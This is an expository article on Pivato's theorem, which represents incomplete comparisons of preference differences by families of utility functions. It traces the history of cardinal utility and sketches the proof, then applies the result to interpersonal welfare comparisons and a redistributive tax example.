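# Pivato's theorem on representing incomplete comparisons of preference differences by a family of utility functions

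## Comparing preference differences before 2012

In utility theory, a comparison of preference differences is a judgement that one change is a greater improvement than another. Some of these judgements are easy. In *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (2012), the mathematician Marcus Pivato gives the example of a bowl of rice, which does more for a starving man than for one who has just feasted. But few people could say with confidence whether curing one person's deafness is a greater gain than lifting another out of poverty.

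Pivato's theorem (Pivato 2013) applies to anyone who can compare some pairs of changes between states but not others. It gives the exact conditions under which a family of utility functions, each assigning a value to every state, represents these comparisons. In such a representation, one change is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the family gives it at least as large an increase in value.

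### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving higher numbers to the things that the person prefers. Suppose someone prefers c to b and b to a. We can represent that ranking by giving a, b and c the numbers 1, 2 and 4, or the numbers 1, 3 and 4. The step from b to c is larger than the step from a to b in the first case, but smaller in the second. If the person's preferences contain only the ranking, they don't determine which step is larger. Utility of this kind is ordinal, which Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, define as unique up to any increasing transformation, meaning that any function that keeps the order represents the same preferences.

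A cardinal utility function can be changed only by multiplying all its values by the same positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If a, b and c have utilities 1, 2 and 4, these may become 12, 14 and 18 but not 1, 3 and 4, and the step from b to c stays twice as large as the step from a to b. Baccelli and Mongin add that this uniqueness holds only once one has chosen to represent comparisons by subtraction. If differences in u represent the comparisons, ratios of the exponential of u represent them too, and the exponential of u cannot be obtained from u by multiplying by a constant and adding another.

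For much of the twentieth century, economists wanted only ordinal utility. Vilfredo Pareto and followers such as John Hicks had found that the theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of baskets of goods. Choices seemed to reveal only a ranking, so comparisons of preference differences seemed to depend on introspection.

### Two readings in terms of choice

The notation x₁ → x₂ means the change from state x₁ to state x₂. Pivato offers two ways to turn the comparison "x₁ → x₂ is at least as good as y₁ → y₂" into an ordinary preference, neither of which requires introspection about strength of feeling.

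One uses lotteries. Let x₁ and x₂ be the starving man's condition without and with the rice, and y₁ and y₂ the well-fed man's. A fair coin decides which condition you will be in. The first lottery yields y₁ or x₂, so that the rice is there if you turn out to be the starving man; the second yields x₁ or y₂, so that it is there if you turn out to be the well-fed one. Someone who maximises expected utility finds the first at least as good exactly when

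½u(y₁) + ½u(x₂) ≥ ½u(x₁) + ½u(y₂),

and moving terms across gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) ≥ u(y₂) − u(y₁).

The other reading uses two time periods instead of a coin flip. You choose between living through the history (x₂, y₁) and the history (x₁, y₂). If you add the utilities of the two periods without discounting the later one, the same rearrangement applies.

The algebra is trivial, but Baccelli and Mongin deny that it settles what the differences mean. Following an argument that Luce and Raiffa made in 1957, they point out that the axioms behind expected utility concern choice among risks, not strength of preference. Suppose a woman values every extra pound equally but dislikes gambling, so she prefers a sure £50 to an even chance of £100 or nothing. On the lottery reading, her choice means that the first £50 is worth more to her than the second. The two-period reading seems open to a similar doubt,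 since the choice could reflect a taste for evenness over time.

Experiments can test how far the two notions differ in practice. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2006), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, measured people's utility for money from risky choices and from introspective judgements of strength of preference. The two measurements agreed once they analysed the risky choices with prospect theory, a model that allows for distorted probabilities and aversion to losses. This gives some support to the lottery reading, but it also suggests that the plain expected-utility version above is too simple.

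### Preorders and the three rules

A preorder is a ranking that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c). It is complete if it ranks every pair and incomplete otherwise.

An unranked pair of changes differs from an equally good pair. Pivato gives an example with several goods that nobody knows how to trade off, but two are enough to show the difference. Suppose a state is a number of loaves and a number of blankets, and one change is at least as good as another only if it adds at least as many of both. A gain of three loaves and a gain of one blanket are then unranked. They are still unranked if the first gain is raised to four loaves, whereas if they had been equally good, the extra loaf would have made the first gain better.

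Pivato studies preorders on changes, written ≽, that obey three rules. He calls them difference preorders. In the illustrations below, (3, 2) means three loaves and two blankets.

*Reversal* (INV) is the condition that if (x₁ → x₂) ≽ (y₁ → y₂), then (y₂ → y₁) ≽ (x₂ → x₁). If one change is at least as good as another, undoing it is no better than undoing the other. For example, going from (0, 0) to (3, 2) is better than going from (5, 1) to (6, 2), because it adds three loaves and two blankets instead of one of each. Losing one of each is therefore better than losing three loaves and two blankets.

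*Chaining* (CAT) requires that if (x₀ → x₁) ≽ (y₀ → y₁) and (x₁ → x₂) ≽ (y₁ → y₂), then (x₀ → x₂) ≽ (y₀ → y₂). If each of two successive steps is at least as good as its counterpart, the combined step must be too. For example, adding (2, 1) is at least as good as adding (1, 1), and adding (3, 1) is at least as good as adding (2, 0), so adding the total of (5, 2) must be at least as good as adding (3, 1).

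Under *order-free chaining* (CAT\*), if (x₀ → x₁) ≽ (y₁ → y₂) and (x₁ → x₂) ≽ (y₀ → y₁), then (x₀ → x₂) ≽ (y₀ → y₂). The condition compares each path's first step with the other's second step. Suppose one path adds (1, 3) and then (4, 1), while another adds (3, 1) and then (1, 2). Ordinary chaining can't rank these paths because their first steps are unranked. CAT\* ranks the first path higher because (1, 3) is better than (1, 2) and (4, 1) is better than (3, 1). The totals are (5, 4) and (4, 3).

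The crosswise rule allows steps to be chained in any order. Going from x to y and back takes the same two steps as going from y to x and back, in the opposite order. Since the order does not matter, x → x and y → y are equally good. Staying put therefore has the same value everywhere, which gives the ranking a common zero.

The rules do not make the ranking complete, as the loaves and blankets show. Nor do they guarantee that any utility function fits.

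### Complete comparisons, from Alt to Köbberling

Pareto wrote in his *Manual* of 1909 that a consumer might know whether moving from one basket of goods to a second satisfied him more than moving from a third to a fourth, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange returned to this passage in 1934 and argued that the comparisons yield a cardinal utility function, but his proof was unsound. The mathematician Franz Alt repaired it in 1936 by deriving the function from axioms for a ranking of pairs of options. Moscati, in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, places the height of the debate between 1934 and 1938, which means that the modern idea of cardinal utility developed during the ordinalist movement rather than before it.

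R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express comparisons of preference differences. In 1938, Paul Samuelson objected to chaining, saying he saw "absolutely no a priori reason" why a person's preferences should obey it (quoted in Baccelli, *Ordinal Utility Differences*, 2023).

Suppes and Winet (1955) partly answered Allen's objection in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*. They imagined giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then offering to swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The swap she chooses is presumably the larger gain, and her choice involves no risk. Baccelli and Mongin reject the lottery reading as evidence of strength of preference but accept this one. They grant that an experimenter would have to force the choice when both swaps were for the worse.

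Suppes and Winet also show how to derive numbers from such comparisons. They choose two options that are not equally good and set the gap between them to 1. One of their eleven axioms guarantees a midpoint between any two options, so they can divide any gap into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. They then compare pieces of the gap they want to measure with pieces of the unit. For example, if half of the gap is no larger than three quarters of the unit, the whole gap is at most 1.5. Finer divisions give tighter upper limits, and the size of the gap is the greatest lower bound of all such limits.

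Suppes and Winet's theorem represents absolute differences, |u(x) − u(y)|, rather than the signed differences needed here, because one of its axioms equates the gap from x to y with the gap from y to x. Baccelli and Mongin call this absurd as a claim about preferences, since it would make a person indifferent between moving to a better option and moving back to the worse one. Suppes and Winet kept track of direction only through a separate ranking of the options. The first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), which Suppes wrote with Krantz, Luce and Tversky, gives a system for signed differences in which the reversal rule replaces that axiom.

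Pivato lists many theorems of this kind, including one by Gérard Debreu (1958). Around that time, some theorists tried to infer preference differences from how often a person picks one option over another. Leonard Savage gave a counterexample about a boy choosing between a pony and a bicycle. The boy wavers in both cases, but slightly favours the pony over a plain bicycle and a fancy bicycle over the pony. These two small differences ought to add up to a fairly small difference between the bicycles, yet he picks the fancy one over the plain one without hesitation.

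The most general result of the kind, in Pivato's judgement, is that of Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, from which the earlier derivations follow as corollaries. Baccelli restates it in a slightly simplified form. It assumes that the set of options has no awkward gaps: if, from a given starting point, one available change is larger than some target and another is smaller, then some available change from that point matches the target exactly, and likewise for changes that end at a given point. Under that assumption, a single real-valued function represents all the comparisons by its differences if and only if the ranking of changes meets these conditions:

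- It is transitive and complete.
- Staying put has the same value everywhere (neutrality).
- It obeys chaining.
- If moving from b to a is at least as good as moving from b to c, then the same holds from any other starting point d (separability).
- No endless series of equal steps, all upward or all downward, stays between two fixed options (the Archimedean condition).

A difference preorder already has much of this. Neutrality follows from order-free chaining, as shown above. Separability follows from chaining if we put the same step, from d to b, in front of both changes. Köbberling's theorem adds completeness, the Archimedean condition and the assumption about gaps.

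A single function can represent comparisons of preference differences only if those comparisons are complete. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the function ranks every pair of changes, including three loaves and one blanket, whether or not the person does.

The Archimedean condition ensures that the utilities are real numbers. Suppose any gain in loaves, however small, outranks every gain in blankets, and blankets only break ties. This ranking is complete and satisfies all three rules. But starting from nothing and adding one blanket at a time gives an endless series of equal improvements that never reaches the value of a single loaf. A real-valued function would have to give each blanket the same positive amount, so enough blankets would be worth more than the loaf. The condition rules out such rankings.

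### Many functions for ordinary incomplete preferences

Meanwhile, other economists had been studying incomplete rankings of states rather than of differences between states. They represented such a ranking with a family of utility functions, so that x is at least as good as y if and only if every function in the family gives x at least as high a number as y. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, credit the idea to Vladimir Levin and the first systematic study to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok, who showed in 2011 that every preorder has such a representation. In 2002, Ok had asked when a finite family is enough.

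Every preorder can be represented by a family of utility functions. For each state a, we can define a function that assigns 1 to every state at least as good as a and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function in the family assigns x at least as high a value as y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y assigns 1 to y and 0 to x.

This method fails for preference differences. Suppose a person judges that going from zero loaves to one is as great an improvement as going from one to two. A function that equals 1 for at least two loaves and 0 otherwise assigns a gain of 0 to the first step and 1 to the second, which contradicts that judgement. Every function in a family that represents comparisons of differences must agree with all the comparisons of gains the person has made, and the work on ordinary preorders does not provide such functions.

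In 2012 there were theorems on preference differences that assumed completeness and produced one real-valued function, and theorems on incomplete preferences that gave only ordinal information. According to Pivato, all earlier work on ranking preference differences assumed completeness, and none of it produced a family of functions. In 2023, Baccelli knew of no work other than Pivato's that directly addressed how to represent incomplete comparisons of differences.

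## The theorem of 2012 and 2013 and how its proof works

Pivato's theorem fills this gap. Suppose a state is a pair of numbers, (health, income), and someone compares changes by the same rule as for the loaves and blankets, so that one change is at least as good as another if and only if it gains at least as much of both. Going from (50, 20) to (60, 25) gains 10 in health and 5 in income. Going from (70, 30) to (75, 32) gains only 5 and 2, so the first change is better. But going from (50, 20) to (60, 21) gains 10 and 1, while going from (50, 20) to (52, 30) gains 2 and 10, so these two changes are unranked.

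### Weak utility functions and families of them

A *weak utility function* is a function u on the states whose differences never contradict the comparisons:

if (x₁ → x₂) ≽ (y₁ → y₂), then u(x₂) − u(x₁) ≥ u(y₂) − u(y₁).

The implication holds in only one direction, so u may rank changes that the person leaves unranked. In the example, health, income and their sum are all weak utility functions. The sum assigns 11 to the gain of (10, 1) and 12 to the gain of (2, 10), so it ranks a pair that the person doesn't. Even a constant function qualifies, because it assigns zero to every change.

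A *multiutility representation* is a family U of weak utility functions that agree on the person's comparisons and on no others:

(x₁ → x₂) ≽ (y₁ → y₂) if and only if u(x₂) − u(x₁) ≥ u(y₂) − u(y₁) for every u in U.

Health and income form such a family. Health rises more with the gain of (10, 1) and income rises more with the gain of (2, 10), so the family leaves that pair unranked. Adding their sum would make no difference, because any change that is larger in both health and income is also larger in their sum. Pivato (2011) points out in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* that a representing family can always be enlarged to include every weak utility function. So a representation fails to exist only when all the weak utility functions agree on some comparison that the person has not made.

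The values of a utility function must allow addition, subtraction and comparison, but they need not be real numbers. Pivato lets each function take its values in any *linearly ordered abelian group*. This is a set with a commutative addition, a zero, a negative for every element, and a complete ranking without ties that stays the same when we add the same element to both sides of a comparison. Examples include the real numbers and pairs of numbers in lexicographic order, which we compare by their first entries, and by their second entries only if the first are equal.

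### Solvability, divisibility and embedding

A difference preorder is *solvable* if, for any states x₁, x₂ and y₁, there is a state y₂ such that the changes x₁ → x₂ and y₁ → y₂ are equally good. If every pair of real numbers is a possible state, the health and income example is solvable, since the same changes in health and income are possible from any starting state. If health can't exceed 100, the example isn't solvable, because a gain of 10 from 95 would lead to a state that doesn't exist.

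A *standard sequence* is a chain of states x₀, x₁, …, x_N in which every step is equally good, such as (50, 20), (53, 21), (56, 22). A difference preorder is *divisible* if, for every standard sequence,

(x₀ → x_N) ≽ (x₀ → x₀) implies (x₀ → x₁) ≽ (x₀ → x₀).

In words, if N equal steps together are no loss, then one of them is no loss. (The reverse implication follows from chaining.) The example is divisible because N equal steps change health and income by N times as much as one step does, so if neither total change is negative, neither single-step change is negative.

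An *embedding* maps the states one to one into a larger set of states with its own difference preorder. The two preorders must be identical on changes between the original states, but the larger one may also compare changes that involve new states. For example, if we cap health at 100, the capped states embed in the full plane of health and income, which is solvable.

### The theorem and two corollaries

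The main result is Theorem 2.1 in the 2012 working paper, and Baccelli cites it as Theorem 2.4 of the 2013 published version. A relation on state changes has a multiutility representation if and only if it embeds in a solvable, divisible difference preorder.

Under the theorem, even someone who compares changes among only a few states may have a representation, as long as there is a richer relation that agrees with all their comparisons and adds no new ones between the original changes.

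As a corollary, Pivato derives a simpler test for relations that are already solvable. Such a relation has a multiutility representation if and only if it is a divisible difference preorder. A second corollary states that a solvable relation can be represented by a single utility function if and only if it is a complete difference preorder.

The second corollary doesn't need to assume divisibility, because completeness implies it. Suppose N equal steps together are at least as good as staying put. If one step were worse than staying put, chaining would make all N together worse too. So one step can't be worse, and in a complete ranking it must therefore be at least as good.

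This corollary assumes a stronger form of solvability than Köbberling's theorem, but it does not need that theorem's Archimedean condition, and its function may take values outside the real numbers. In the 2011 paper, Pivato conjectured that every complete difference preorder comes from one utility function with values in some linearly ordered abelian group, and the corollary proves this for the solvable ones.

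### From comparisons to functions

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, it is enough to find a family of utility functions that represents the larger relation, which is solvable and divisible. Restricting each function to the original states then gives a family that represents the original relation.

We first sort the changes into classes of equally good ones. In the example, a class is a pair of gains, such as (10, 5). To add class b to class a, we take any change x → y in a. Solvability guarantees a state z such that y → z belongs to b, and the sum a + b is the class of x → z. Chaining ensures that the sum doesn't depend on which changes we pick, because replacing each step with an equally good one leaves the total equally good. The class of staying put is zero, and reversing a change gives the negative of its class.

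The addition is commutative (a + b = b + a) because order-free chaining (CAT\*) makes two routes equally good if they take the same two kinds of step in opposite orders. The conditions used so far do not guarantee commutativity.

The classes inherit a ranking from the changes in them. By chaining, a comparison between two classes still holds when the same class is added to both sides. The classes therefore form an abelian group with a partial order, meaning a ranking without ties that may leave some pairs unranked.

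Now choose a starting state o and let U(x) be the class of o → x. Going from o to x₁ and then to x₂ has the same total as going from o to x₂ directly, so

U(x₂) − U(x₁) = the class of x₁ → x₂.

The differences in U therefore reproduce the person's comparisons exactly, including which differences the person can't compare. In the example, with o = (0, 0), the value of the state (50, 20) is the pair (50, 20) itself. But U isn't yet a utility function in the required sense, because its values are only partially ordered.

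Divisibility deals with this. In the group, it becomes the condition that if N·g ≥ 0 for some positive whole number N, then g ≥ 0. Pivato then uses a theorem from a book by the algebraist László Fuchs: a partial order with this property is the intersection of all the linear orders that extend it and respect addition. This means that one element is at least as great as another in the partial order if and only if it is at least as great in all of those linear orders.

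If g ≥ 0 is not among the comparisons, the proof needs a linear order in which g is negative, so we try declaring −g positive. This could cause a contradiction only if some positive multiple of g were already known to be at least zero. But then divisibility would give g ≥ 0, contrary to our assumption. The declaration therefore causes no contradiction, and we can go on ranking unranked elements until none are left. If there are infinitely many, this stage needs a form of the axiom of choice.

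Each linear order turns U into one utility function. The functions all assign the same group elements to the states and differ only in how they rank those elements. For health and income, one order puts health first and uses income to break ties, while another does the reverse. The first ranks a gain of (10, 1) above a gain of (2, 10), and the second ranks it below. One change ranks above another in both orders only if it brings at least as much of both goods, so these two orders are enough to represent the comparisons. If the original relation is complete, the group is already linearly ordered and there is only one function.

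Pivato's own proof builds the group from automorphisms, which are one-to-one rearrangements of all the states that turn every change into an equally good one. Adding 10 to everyone's health and 5 to everyone's income is an example. Pivato first adds duplicate states so that every set of equally good states has the same size. Solvability then ensures that, for any two states, some automorphism carries the first to the second. By CAT\*, an automorphism improves every state by the same amount. Automorphisms that produce the same improvement are treated as one element, and adding two elements means carrying out one automorphism after the other. This gives the same group as before.

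Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, builds a similar group from formal differences between options and describes it as a generalisation of Pivato's difference preorders. But Aryal starts only from a ranking of the options, which can't represent a judgement that one improvement is larger than another unless the ranking already implies it.

### From functions back to comparisons

The converse starts with a representing family and constructs the larger relation. Each function u in the family has its own value group. Pivato forms new states by choosing one value from each group, in every possible combination, and compares changes between them value by value. He maps each original state x to the list of its utilities, along with a label that distinguishes it from other states with the same utilities.

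Since the family represents the original comparisons, comparing these lists reproduces them, so the placement is an embedding. The larger relation is solvable because we can add any list of differences to any starting list. It is also divisible. If one step lowered an entry in the list, N equal steps would lower it too, because a sum of negative elements in a linearly ordered group is negative. So if N equal steps together lower no entry, one step lowers none either.

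For health and income, this construction turns whatever collection of states we began with into the full plane, apart from the labels.

### Relations that have no representation

Without divisibility, a solvable difference preorder can lack a representation. Let the states be the integers, and let one change be at least as good as another if it is at least as large and their sizes differ by an even number. Going from 0 to 2 is better than staying at 0, but going from 0 to 1 can't be compared with staying at 0, because the sizes 1 and 0 differ by an odd number. Yet 0, 1, 2 is a standard sequence, so the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equal, and together they are a gain even though neither can be compared with no change.

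Any weak utility function must give both steps the same value d. Since 2d ≥ 0, d must also be nonnegative. Going from 0 to 1 is therefore no loss under any weak utility function, although the relation does not include that judgement.

This relation still has a *strong utility function*, a weak utility function that also gives a strictly larger difference wherever the comparison is strict. Its values are the integers themselves. Pivato shows that a strong utility function exists under a weaker condition than divisibility. It is enough that the relation embeds in a solvable difference preorder where, if N equal steps together are exactly as good as no change, one step is too. In the proof, this condition guarantees at least one suitable linear order on the group, but not enough of them to recover the gaps in the relation.

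Even the weaker condition isn't necessary for a strong utility function to exist. Suppose a state consists of an integer and a dial with three positions. One change is better than another if it adds more to the integer. If two changes add the same amount, they are equally good when they turn the dial equally far and unranked otherwise. Turning the dial one notch three times, without changing the integer, returns it to its starting position, so the three turns together equal no change. But a single turn is unranked against no change, so the condition fails. The integer alone is still a strong utility function.

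A relation can also be divisible and still have no representation. Take six states, x₀, x₁, x₂, y₀, y₁ and y₂, with these comparisons:

- x₀ → x₁ and x₁ → x₂ are equally good.
- y₀ → y₁ and y₁ → y₂ are equally good.
- x₀ → x₂ is better than y₀ → y₂.

The x-states might be levels of a patient's health and the y-states levels of income, so that two equal improvements in health are together preferred to two equal pay rises. Let the relation be the smallest difference preorder that contains these comparisons. (Pivato lists its members, but the list omits some that CAT\* requires, such as (x₀ → y₀) ≽ (x₂ → y₂).) This relation does not rank one x-step against one y-step, because the three rules provide no way to derive a comparison of single steps from a comparison of two steps with two steps.

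If a weak utility function values an x-step at a and a y-step at b, then 2a ≥ 2b, so a ≥ b. Once again, all the weak utility functions agree on a comparison that the relation lacks. Divisibility, as defined, doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when a run of equal steps is at least as good as staying put, and here neither the two x-steps nor the two y-steps are ranked against staying put.

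This relation cannot be embedded in a solvable, divisible difference preorder. If such a preorder contained these states and kept the original comparisons, then by solvability it would also contain a change worth one x-step minus one y-step. Making that change twice would be no loss, so by divisibility, making it once would be no loss either. One x-step would then be at least as good as one y-step. The original relation lacks this comparison, and an embedding may not add it.

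This makes the theorem harder to apply than it looks, since checking whether the original relation is divisible may reveal nothing. Pivato gives a test that is easier to use for relations in which every change begins an endless standard sequence. Such a relation has a representation if and only if it is divisible and embeds in a solvable difference preorder, which need not itself be divisible. The proof extends the larger relation by counting one change as at least as good as another whenever, for some N, N repetitions of the first are at least as good as N repetitions of the second. This adds no comparisons among the original relation's own changes when that relation is divisible and has endless standard sequences.

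### Values beyond the real numbers

Suppose health has absolute priority over income, as loaves had over blankets in the earlier example. The resulting relation is complete and solvable, so a single utility function represents it. This function assigns each state the pair (health, income), with pairs ordered lexicographically.

No family of real-valued functions could do the same. As with the blankets, every real-valued weak utility function must value a gain in income at zero, because otherwise enough such gains would outweigh a gain in health. Under every such function, staying put would then be at least as good as a gain in income, which is false in this relation.

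Pivato takes no position on whether people can or should have such priorities, but he does not want the theorem to exclude them. Values outside the real numbers also arise in choices over an infinite future and under uncertainty, and allowing them makes the proofs simpler. The health and income example shows why, since the proof produced two lexicographic functions there even though the real-valued functions health and income would have worked.

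Work on lotteries shows how much requiring utilities to be real-valued can complicate matters. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, ask when a family of real-valued expected-utility functions represents incomplete preferences. The preferences must satisfy the usual independence axiom and a continuity condition: if mixing any amount of x into y, however little, gives something better than z, then y is at least as good as z. Lexicographic priorities violate the continuity condition. McCarthy and colleagues also prove that when the possible outcomes are uncountable, as with all amounts of money, some preferences satisfy both conditions but still have no such family.

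For difference preorders, guaranteeing that the utility functions take real values requires an Archimedean condition, which makes the theorem much less general. Pivato discusses this issue in the published version of 2013, where he also explains in what sense the representation is unique up to affine transformations. For real-valued utility, these transformations are the changes of unit and zero point that any cardinal utility function allows. In other value groups, a map that preserves order and addition replaces multiplication by a positive constant.

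Such maps can do more than change the units. When health has absolute priority, we could replace each value (h, m) by (2h, 5h + 3m). A change that improves health still counts as a gain, whatever happens to income, and between changes with equal effects on health, the one that adds more income still ranks higher. The new function therefore represents the same comparisons, although its second entry mixes income with health.

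## Welfare comparisons between people, and the dispute over cardinal utility, 2011 to 2024

Pivato developed the theory of difference preorders for a problem in welfare economics. Most policies help some people and harm others, so judging a policy by its total effect requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Alfred Marshall had treated everyone's welfare as fully comparable. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins replied that such comparisons were value judgements with no scientific content.

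### Partial comparability

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that many everyday judgements fit neither view, and developed a range of assumptions between the two. In his example, we can judge whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with anyone else's pain.

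*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) describes Sen's method for ranking policies. Each person has a utility function, and a weight converts that person's units to a common scale. Nobody knows the exact weights, only their range. One policy ranks above another if its weighted total is higher for every set of weights in the range. If Nero gains 1 unit from burning Rome and each of 100,000 equally weighted Romans loses 1, the fire does harm overall unless Nero's weight could be at least 100,000 times theirs. If the range includes all positive weights, only policies that harm nobody can rank above the status quo. If it contains just one set of weights, the method is ordinary utilitarianism.

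Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many policy questions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. He also argues that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone who saves for old age, or decides whether to take antidepressants, compares their present welfare with that of a future self who may have different tastes and moods. These examples are better evidence that welfare can be compared between similar minds than between very different ones.

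### From personal changes to social changes

The model in Pivato's 2011 working paper starts from comparisons of gains instead of utility functions and weights. The final version appeared in *Theory and Decision* in 2015.

A personal state covers everything that bears on how well someone is doing, including health, wealth, personality, beliefs and desires. Because psychology is part of the state, comparing two people's gains means comparing two changes in personal state. A difference preorder contains the comparisons we can make. A social state assigns a personal state to each member of the population, and a social state change is a move from one social state to another.

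A rule for ranking social state changes is admissible if it is a preorder that obeys reversal, chaining and order-free chaining, along with two further conditions. (Pivato's term for such a rule is a social difference preorder.)

- *Pareto*: if each person's change under one policy is at least as good as that person's change under another, the first social change is at least as good as the second. *Strong Pareto* adds that the first is strictly better if at least one person's change is strictly better.
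- *Anonymity*: if people merely trade places, so that the same personal states occur with different labels attached, this is no better or worse than no change at all. Someone who took over all of Ann's state, including her memories and character, would simply be Ann.

In an infinite population, Pivato applies anonymity only when finitely many people trade places. If there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative, and everyone moves up one level, then everyone gains but the same levels are occupied as before. Under unrestricted anonymity, this would count as no change.

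### Why the rules add up gains

To define a *quasi-utilitarian* rule, choose a family V of weak utility functions on personal states. Suppose that one policy takes each person i from xᵢ to xᵢ′ and another takes that person from yᵢ to yᵢ′. In a finite population, the first is at least as good if and only if

Σ [v(xᵢ′) − v(xᵢ)] ≥ Σ [v(yᵢ′) − v(yᵢ)] for every v in V.

The rule ranks one policy at least as high as another when its total gain is at least as large under every function in the family. Suppose, as before, that the family consists of health and income. If Ann gains 10 in health and 1 in income, while Bob loses 4 in health and gains 3 in income, the totals are +6 and +4, so the rule ranks the policy above doing nothing. The Pareto condition doesn't rank the policy against doing nothing, because Bob's change is unranked against no change. If Bob loses 12 in health instead, the totals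 are −2 and +4, and the rule leaves the policy unranked too.

A social welfare function is a weak utility function for society as a whole. Pivato's first main result is that, in a finite population, a family of social welfare functions represents an admissible rule if and only if the rule is quasi-utilitarian.

The sum comes from Pareto and anonymity. If only Ann's state changes, from x to y, then by Pareto the value of this change doesn't depend on the other people's states, because staying put has the same value in every state. By anonymity, the change would have the same value if Bob made it. So any social welfare function W rises by an amount that depends only on x and y, which we can write as u(y) − u(x). Moving people one at a time then shows that W is a constant plus the sum of everyone's u. Pareto also ensures that u is a weak utility function.

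When the comparisons are complete and the values are real numbers, this is ordinary utilitarianism. Earlier theorems by Dyer and Sarin and by Harvey gave similar results for this case, and Pivato's result extends them to incomplete comparisons.

The result depends heavily on the Pareto condition, which applies to the sizes of people's gains, whatever their starting points. A gain to someone badly off therefore counts the same as an equal gain to someone well off. A person who wants to give priority to the worst off would reject the condition, and the result gives them no further reason to accept it.

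### The common core of all admissible rules

A smaller family of functions usually ranks more policies. If we decide that health matters twice as much as income, the single function 2 × health + income ranks every pair of policies. But it also adds comparisons between people that the difference preorder lacks. For example, it ranks a gain of 10 in health and 1 in income for Ann above a gain of 2 in health and 10 in income for Bob, by 21 to 14.

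Pivato's second main result identifies the judgements that don't depend on such choices. It applies when the population is finite and the difference preorder is solvable and divisible, and so has a multiutility representation. Under these conditions, whenever the quasi-utilitarian rule that uses the whole family of utility functions ranks one social change at least as high as another, so does every other admissible rule.

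The 2011 paper calls solvability "empathy", because it means that a person in any state can imagine an exact counterpart to any change someone else might undergo. The proof uses these counterparts to turn changes for many people into a change for one person. Given any state w₀, solvability provides a state w₁ such that w₀ → w₁ is as good as Ann's change, and then a state w₂ such that w₁ → w₂ is as good as Bob's.

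By Pareto, the policy is exactly as good as one that moves Ann from w₀ to w₁ and Bob from w₁ to w₂. By anonymity, we can exchange their final states, so that Ann goes from w₀ to w₂ and Bob stays at w₁. The whole effect is now a single personal change, which in the example is a gain of 6 in health and 4 in income. We can do the same with any rival policy and compare the two personal changes. If every utility function assigns the first change at least as high a value as the second, the difference preorder ranks it at least as high, and by Pareto every admissible rule must rank the first policy at least as high as its rival.

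### A tax that loses most of its revenue

Pivato applies the model to a redistributive tax. A personal state now consists of a personality type and an amount of money. The benefit of r dollars is log₂ r, so each doubling of wealth adds one unit. We don't know exactly how one person's units compare with another's, but we can say that one person's gain is greater than another's if it is more than twice as large in these units.

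| | Before | After | Change in dollars | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juan | $128 | $513 | +385 | +2.003 |
| Sue | $2,047 | $1,024 | −1,023 | −0.999 |

The tax takes $1,023 from Sue, but Juan receives only $385. The other $638 is lost to administrative costs, weaker incentives to work, waste or corruption. Yet every admissible rule ranks the tax at least as high as doing nothing.

This follows from comparing Juan's gain with a move from $1,024 to $2,048 by someone of Sue's type. That move is one doubling, worth exactly 1 unit, and Juan's gain is more than twice as large. By Pareto, the tax is therefore at least as good as an imaginary policy in which Sue falls from $2,047 to $1,024 while a second person of her type rises from $1,024 to $2,048. If these two exchange final states, one stays at $1,024 and the other moves from $2,047 to $2,048. The imaginary policy thus amounts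 to a gift of one dollar, so under strong Pareto the tax is strictly better than doing nothing.

The argument assumes only that Juan gains more than Sue loses, not that he is worse off than she is. But it also depends on the logarithm and the factor of 2, which are assumed for the example, not estimated. If the uncertainty were a factor of 3, Juan would have to receive about $895 of Sue's $1,023 for the transfer to pass the same test. With a factor of 4, he would have to receive more than Sue pays.

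### When some changes have no counterpart

The tax argument uses only states already in the model. The common-core result needs the much stronger assumption that every change has an equally good counterpart from every starting state. If there is a best possible life, for instance, nobody living it can gain as much as someone worse off. If there are only finitely many states, a relation with a multiutility representation can be solvable only when all changes are equally good. Pivato calls the assumption "somewhat restrictive" and leaves open whether a weaker one would be enough.

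Embedding the states in a larger set, as in the representation theorem, doesn't remove the difficulty. The proof would then rely on states that exist only in the larger set, and an admissible rule for the original states need not extend to them.

Pivato's partial reply is the *net gain* rule, which requires neither solvability nor utility functions. The rule compares two policies by dividing the population into groups, once for each policy, and pairing the groups off. Within each pair, it links the first group's changes under the first policy into one chain of personal states, and the second group's changes under the second policy into another. The links need not match the real changes exactly, as long as they never overstate the first policy's gains or understate the second's. If the first chain is at least as great an improvement as the second in every pair, the first policy ranks at least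 as high as the second.

Every admissible rule agrees with every comparison that the net gain rule makes, and Pivato uses this to prove the tax result. When the difference preorder is solvable, the net gain rule coincides with the common core. Otherwise, the net gain rule may not be admissible and may miss some comparisons on which all admissible rules agree.

### Differences from a merely ordinal ranking

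The net gain rule can work with very little information. Suppose we know that welfare has six levels, from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), but not how far apart they are. A policy raises Ann from 2 to 6 and lowers Bob from 5 to 3, so the two occupied levels change from 2 and 5 to 3 and 6. Anonymity and Pareto therefore require every admissible rule to rank the policy at least as high as doing nothing.

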